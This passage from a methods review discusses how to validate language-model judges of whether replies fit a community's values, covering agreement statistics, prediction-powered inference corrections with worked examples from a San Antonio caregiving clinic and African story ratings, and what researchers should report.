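The two versions of the priority sentence contain the same words in a different order. In the original, the mother stays at home only while the daughter can keep her job. In the edited version, the daughter keeps her job only while her mother can stay at home. A measure that counts words would give both the same score, but caregivers who put family first should prefer the edited version.

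In family advice, changing "could" to "must" turns a suggestion into an obligation. This change resembles the edits the judges most often missed. A judge that misses it might not be able to tell advice that allows families to differ from advice that requires every family to do the same thing.

Researchers shouldn't decide on their own which edits are relevant. For an elder who expects *respeto*, changing the Spanish *tú* to the more formal *usted* may concern a value, even though it could look like a matter of tone. Researchers can show people both versions without identifying the edit, as Chen and colleagues did. Caregivers would say which version fits the community better, and the researchers would test the judge on pairs where most caregivers agreed. If caregivers were split, the researchers could check whether the judge predicted the split.

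### Why agreement alone is weak evidence

Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It counts a new arrest as a new crime, although police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders. COMPAS would probably agree with other software that also relies on arrests, and this could give its users a false sense of security.

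Agreement between a model and people can have the same weakness. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. The model's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. The raters and the model took negative words as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

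Caregivers' ratings are direct evidence if they only say whether a reply represents them. If they had to predict whether their neighbours would accept it, a judge could agree with their ratings because it shared their wrong guesses.

An agreement coefficient can also be high because part of the task is easy. The three *RECOM* judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 for faithfulness, but half of the answers in this calculation were mismatched. If three judges gave every mismatched answer a 1 and every matched answer a random score of 2, 3 or 4, they would agree only by chance about which matched answers are better. Yet their alpha would be 0.87 under the rank-based version that *RECOM* used.

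Krishnappa and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer because alpha, like the ICC, tends to be low when scores are close together. But the combined figure can't show whether the judges agree about real answers.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates a similar problem with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points and got 4.7% of its decisions wrong. Its KR-20 was 0.522, while a perfect judge would have scored 0.523. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed.

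Zhu recommends also calculating such a coefficient from the correct labels to show what an error-free judge would get on the same texts. The judge's error rates are even more useful. Claude accepted 10.4% of points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of points that were there. A clinic could use figures like these to learn whether a judge is more likely to approve bad advice or reject good advice.

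Agreement with people's majority choices is also hard to interpret if superficial features predict those choices. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tested them on four public collections of paired answers. The predictors picked the preferred answer 55 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, where people had voted for the better answer. A judge could match many of those votes without understanding either answer, although the voters may really have preferred answers with those features.

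In San Antonio, researchers could build a simple rule based on a reply's length and the number of Spanish words in it. If this rule matched caregivers' choices 65% of the time, a judge that matched 70% would be only five percentage points better. Pairs of replies with similar lengths and the same cultural references would make a better test, because the simple rule would no longer help.

The source of the labels matters too. Researchers might ask one model to write some replies as an insider and others as an outsider, then treat the insider replies as correct. In a collection of texts labelled by how they were produced, Chen and colleagues' predictors chose the right text 99.6% of the time. A judge could score very well on such a test by recognising the style each prompt produces.

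### Predicting what members later accept

A valid score should also predict something that researchers didn't use to calculate it. If caregivers rate the shared-care reply highly, other caregivers should be more likely to accept it when they need such advice. Researchers could give families replies with a range of scores and ask a month later whether they followed the advice, showed it to relatives or would send it to a friend.

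Whether a daughter follows a reply's advice doesn't show whether the reply reflected her values. She may ignore good advice because she can't afford a carer, or follow advice she dislikes because she has no alternative. Researchers would also need to ask why she made her choice. Asking whether relatives objected, and to what, would give clearer evidence.

The same study could compare the three scoring methods, including a panel's scores from before and after its discussion. But with 50 replies, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68, so detecting small differences between the methods would require a larger study.

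No published study appears to have followed a community's members over time to see whether scores for fidelity to their values predict what they accept. The table shows how well each method has done on this test and the others. "Untested" means the method seems not to have been tested directly on free-form text about a community.

| Evidence | Member ratings | Deliberative panels | Model judges |
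|---|---|---|---|
| Covers what members care about | Partly shown; members notice values, but one overall score mixes them with facts and style | Partly shown; discussions revealed missing details that individual scoring couldn't capture | Failed in the African study, where judges and members mostly marked different passages |
| Agrees with a different method | Untested | Untested | Mixed; close to members' ratings for Luo stories, but not for AmaXhosa stories |
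| Is separate from fluency | Shown for one Igbo linguist | Untested | Failed for Igbo answers |
| Is separate from neutrality | Some support, from seven generators | Untested | Untested |
| Tells communities apart | Unclear; averages differed in the African study, but members rated only their own community's stories | Untested | Failed for average scores in the African study, where two judges rated all five communities about the same |
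| Reacts to changed values | Untested with minimal edits | Untested | Shown for replies with clearly different values; untested with minimal edits |
| Predicts later acceptance | Untested | Untested | Untested |

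## How can human ratings and model judges be combined?

Member ratings are slow to collect, and a model judge's scores can be 40 points too high on average. To reduce both problems, researchers can have the judge score every text and members score a random sample of the same texts. They then adjust the judge's overall average by the average gap between judge and member scores in that sample.

### Correcting the judge's average

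Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. It generalises a technique that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. For an average score, the formula is

corrected mean = judge's mean on the texts members didn't score − average gap in the sample

The gap for each text is the judge's score minus the members' score.

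In an invented example that resembles the Xichangana case, a generator has written 1,040 stories. Members score 40 of them, picked at random, and the judge scores them all. The judge's mean score is 65 on both the 40 stories members have read and the 1,000 they haven't. The members' mean score is 25. The average gap is therefore 40 points, and the corrected mean is 65 − 40 = 25.

The members' ratings alone would also have given 25. The judge's scores change the estimate when the sample happens to be unrepresentative. If the judge's scores had averaged only 61 on the sampled stories, those stories would probably be a little worse than the rest. The gap between the judge's and the members' averages would then be 36, and the corrected mean would be 29.

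The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, but the sample has to be random and the judge has to be independent of it. If a researcher picks 40 stories because they are interesting, the gap in those stories may not hold for the other 1,000. The gap will also look too small if researchers adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with the human ratings of those 40 stories. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives the result they want, and recommends tuning the judge on separate texts.

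The margin of error is unreliable when very few texts have human ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated texts for each generator or condition, and the accompanying software reports no corrected results below 15. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its formulas became noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20.

### How much work does the judge save?

The simple correction can make an estimate less precise. Suppose members' scores for the invented stories have a standard deviation of 5 points, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The members' ratings alone give a mean of 25 with a 95% margin of error of ±1.5 points. With the correction, the margin grows to ±2.8 points.

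*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) shows that the simple correction doesn't help when a model's scores vary too much compared with people's. At a correlation of 0.5, it helps only if the judge's scores are less spread out than the members'. The real Xichangana readers gave nearly all the stories similar low scores, so a judge's scores could easily be more spread out than theirs.

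*PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by giving the judge a weight, w:

corrected mean = members' mean + w × (judge's mean on the other texts − judge's mean in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. If members score n texts and the judge scores N others, the best weight is

w = correlation × (members' standard deviation ÷ judge's standard deviation) ÷ (1 + n ÷ N)

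In the example, w is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1.04 = 0.24, and the margin of error falls to ±1.4. With the unlucky sample, the estimate would move from 25 to 26 instead of to 29. In large samples, the weighted estimate is always at least as precise as one from member ratings alone.

Still, a reduction from ±1.5 to ±1.4 is small. When the judge scores many more texts than members do, the variance of the estimate falls to about 1 − r² of what member ratings alone would give, where r is the correlation between the judge's and members' scores. That is 25% lower at a correlation of 0.5 and 77% lower at 0.88. Arawjo also gives a formula for how many human-rated texts would be equally informative without a judge:

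equivalent number of rated texts = n ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − n ÷ all texts))

The table applies both formulas to GPT-5.5's correlations with members in the African study, assuming that members score 40 of 1,040 stories:

| Community | Correlation | Reduction in variance with many judged texts | What 40 rated stories are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.88 | 77% | 157 |
| Hausa | 0.70 | 49% | 76 |
| Kikuyu | 0.51 | 26% | 53 |
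| Xichangana | 0.51 | 26% | 53 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.28 | 8% | 43 |

Adding the judge makes the Luo ratings as informative as almost four times as many ratings, but it adds the equivalent of only three AmaXhosa ratings. The judge therefore saves the least work for the communities it has learned least about, where researchers may also have the most trouble finding raters.

Bias in a model judge's scores doesn't affect how much work it saves. GPT-5.5 scored the Xichangana stories far too high and the Kikuyu stories too low, but it saves the same amount of work on both because its correlation with human ratings was the same. The correction removes a constant error of any size, but it can't add information about which stories members prefer.

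Having the judge score more texts soon stops helping. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that people must still rate at least 1 − r² times as many texts as they would without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. To match the precision of 100 human-rated stories without a judge, researchers would need people to rate at least 23 Luo stories or 92 AmaXhosa stories, even if the judge scored a million.

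By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and not worth using if r² is below 0.2. All five judges in the African study are worth using for Luo and Hausa stories, but only the larger Qwen model is worth using for Kikuyu stories. None reaches 0.4 for Xichangana, and all five are below 0.2 for AmaXhosa. These correlations come from about 40 stories per community, so a judge close to either limit could be misclassified.

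### Comparing two generators

Developers often want to know which of two generators a community prefers. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used six sets of machine translations to test the correction on this kind of question. People had rated all the translations, so the researchers could hide most of the ratings and check their estimates against the full set.

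The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model metric, contained the real difference between two translation systems about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. Translation quality is partly subjective, so the result is encouraging for ratings of values. But caregivers can't check advice about a mother's care against a source text, the way people who know both languages can check a translation.

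When researchers compare two generators, the number of human ratings a model judge saves depends on how well its score differences correlate with people's. For each prompt, researchers subtract one generator's score from the other's, once with people's ratings and once with the judge's, and correlate the two sets of differences. A judge's scores might correlate well with caregivers' ratings overall because both are low for replies about nursing homes, yet the judge might be poor at telling which of two such replies caregivers prefer.

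The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a short scale, uncorrected judge scores were most likely to show a false difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores have too little random error to hide a small bias, which then looks like a real difference.

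A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In an example constructed by Arawjo, a student builds an AI companion for practising job interviews, then makes its written feedback plainer and shorter. The change improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the model judge tends to give longer texts higher scores and rates the new version 0.08 points lower. The judge's agreement with human ratings is 0.83, so the student has little reason to distrust it. Correcting the judge's scores with human ratings of 15 texts per version gives an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. A judge with the same bias could miss an improvement in a chatbot that gave San Antonio families shorter replies.

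The gap between the judge's scores and members' ratings can differ between generators, so a gap measured for one shouldn't be reused for the next. Suppose the judge gives the old generator's stories 65 points on average and members give them 25, a gap of 40. If the judge gives a new generator's stories 70, subtracting the old gap gives 30, an apparent improvement of 5 points. But if the new stories are more fluent without being any truer to the community, the judge might overrate them by 50 points. Members would then give them only 20, which is 5 points worse than before.

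Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, using test questions with known answers. Fiedler scored how well judges could tell right answers from wrong ones, from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Applying the same correction to both generators produced an estimate that ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence.

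Members therefore need to rate a sample from each generator. The generators should answer the same prompts if possible, since Gao and colleagues found that this made comparisons more precise in nearly all cases.

### What the correction can't repair

The margin of error in the Xichangana example accounts for chance in which stories were read, but not in which members read them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method also leaves out disagreement between raters. Suppose individual readers' average scores typically differ from the community's average by 8 points because some readers are stricter than others. The average of four readers would then typically be off by 4 points, so a margin of ±1.4 would be far too narrow. Having the judge score another 10,000 stories wouldn't reduce this error, but recruiting 12 more readers would halve it. If all the readers are friends of the same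 parish priest, even a large group could give a precise estimate of how that circle, rather than the whole community, would score the stories.

A poor rubric causes a similar problem. If members score stories by how many cultural details they contain, the corrected mean is a good estimate of cultural detail, not of fit with the community's values. The correction also preserves any distortion caused by making members choose one answer when they consider two reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study of rating indeterminacy, points out that prediction-powered inference depends on these forced-choice ratings and can therefore mislead.

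Correcting an average doesn't correct the scores of individual texts. Imagine that half of a chatbot's replies resemble the care-home reply and half the shared-care reply:

| Type of reply | Judge's average | Caregivers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Care-home | 70 | 30 |
| Shared-care | 40 | 80 |
| All replies | 55 | 55 |

The overall gap is zero, so the judge's average needs no correction. But if a clinic sent out every reply the judge scored above 60, most of them would be replies caregivers reject. This judge could still help estimate the overall average, with a negative weight w, because a negative correlation is as informative as a positive one.

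Even when a judge tends to give higher scores to the texts that members rate higher, its scores may be of little use for decisions about individual texts. In the Xichangana example, predicting that every story will get the members' average score gives a typical error of 5 points, and using the judge's score as well reduces this only to 4.3.

The gap can also change over time. Researchers need new member ratings when the generator changes or when families start asking about different things. If only the judge changes, they can have the new judge score the same texts and compare its scores with the existing member ratings. A newer judge isn't necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), only one step up in size within the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, brought a robust improvement, while successive MiniMax releases brought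 none. Companies can also update a model without notice, as Chehbouni and colleagues warn, so researchers should regularly have the judge rescore a few old texts to see whether its scores have changed.

### A division of labour

Panels, individual members and model judges can each do the work they are best at. Suppose the San Antonio clinic wants to know how well 1,040 chatbot replies reflect caregivers' values.

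A panel would first settle the rubric by discussing replies that caregivers disagree on. Because these replies aren't typical, the clinic must keep them out of the sample it uses for the correction, but it could use them to tune the judge's prompt.

The clinic might then recruit 20 other caregivers, ten who care for a parent at home and ten whose parent lives in a nursing home. They would score 40 replies picked at random, without discussing them or seeing the judge's scores. At two minutes per reply, scoring 40 would take each person 80 minutes, compared with nearly 35 hours for all 1,040.

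Finally, the judge would score every reply, and the clinic would calculate a separate correction for each group. If the judge's scores average 60 on both the sample and the other replies, while home caregivers' ratings average 45 and nursing-home families' ratings average 70, the corrected means are 45 and 70. A single correction would give 57.5 and hide the disagreement. The judge needs to score each reply only once, but each group has to supply its own ratings. The clinic should also calculate the judge's correlation with each group, because a judge might predict one group's ratings well and the other's badly.

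Ochieng and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which researchers check model judges against each community's ratings to see where people still need to review texts. Their published data include members' scores for all 199 stories, so researchers could run a small test of the correction by hiding most of the scores, estimating each community's average from the rest, and comparing that estimate with the actual average.

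The clinic can also collect more human ratings on subjects where the judge does badly. In Kim's example, there are 500 texts of each of two kinds, and r² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. To match the precision of 200 rated texts, people need to rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. If both kinds were sampled at the same rate, they would need to rate about 101. The clinic would have to weight the ratings to account for the unequal sampling. The saving is modest, but the extra ratings would also give the clinic better information about the subjects its judge rates least accurately.

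The clinic could use the corrected means to choose a generator, but these methods don't make it safe to send individual replies unread. It could then have caregivers approve standard replies to the most sensitive questions, such as when to consider a nursing home.

### What researchers should report

Chehbouni and colleagues' LLJ Cards cover a judge's context, criteria, testing, final set-up and evaluation. Arawjo adds a checklist for studies that combine human and model ratings. For a study of a community's values, the two suggest reporting:

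- what decision the scores will support, who will use them, and what harm a wrong score could do
- who wrote the rubric, what it leaves out, and whether it changed after researchers tested the judge
- how researchers recruited members, how many came from each subgroup, and how far they agreed
- the judge's exact version, the date of use, its settings and full prompt, and which alternatives the researchers tried
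- how researchers chose the sample for members to rate, and whether they kept it separate from the texts used to tune the judge
- for each community and subgroup, the judge's uncorrected mean, the average gap, r², and the corrected mean with its margin of error
- how many member ratings the result is equivalent to
- when researchers will check the judge again, and which changes would require new member ratings

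If members consent and nobody can identify them from the data, publishing the individual ratings also lets others repeat the correction or calculate it for a subgroup the original study didn't consider.
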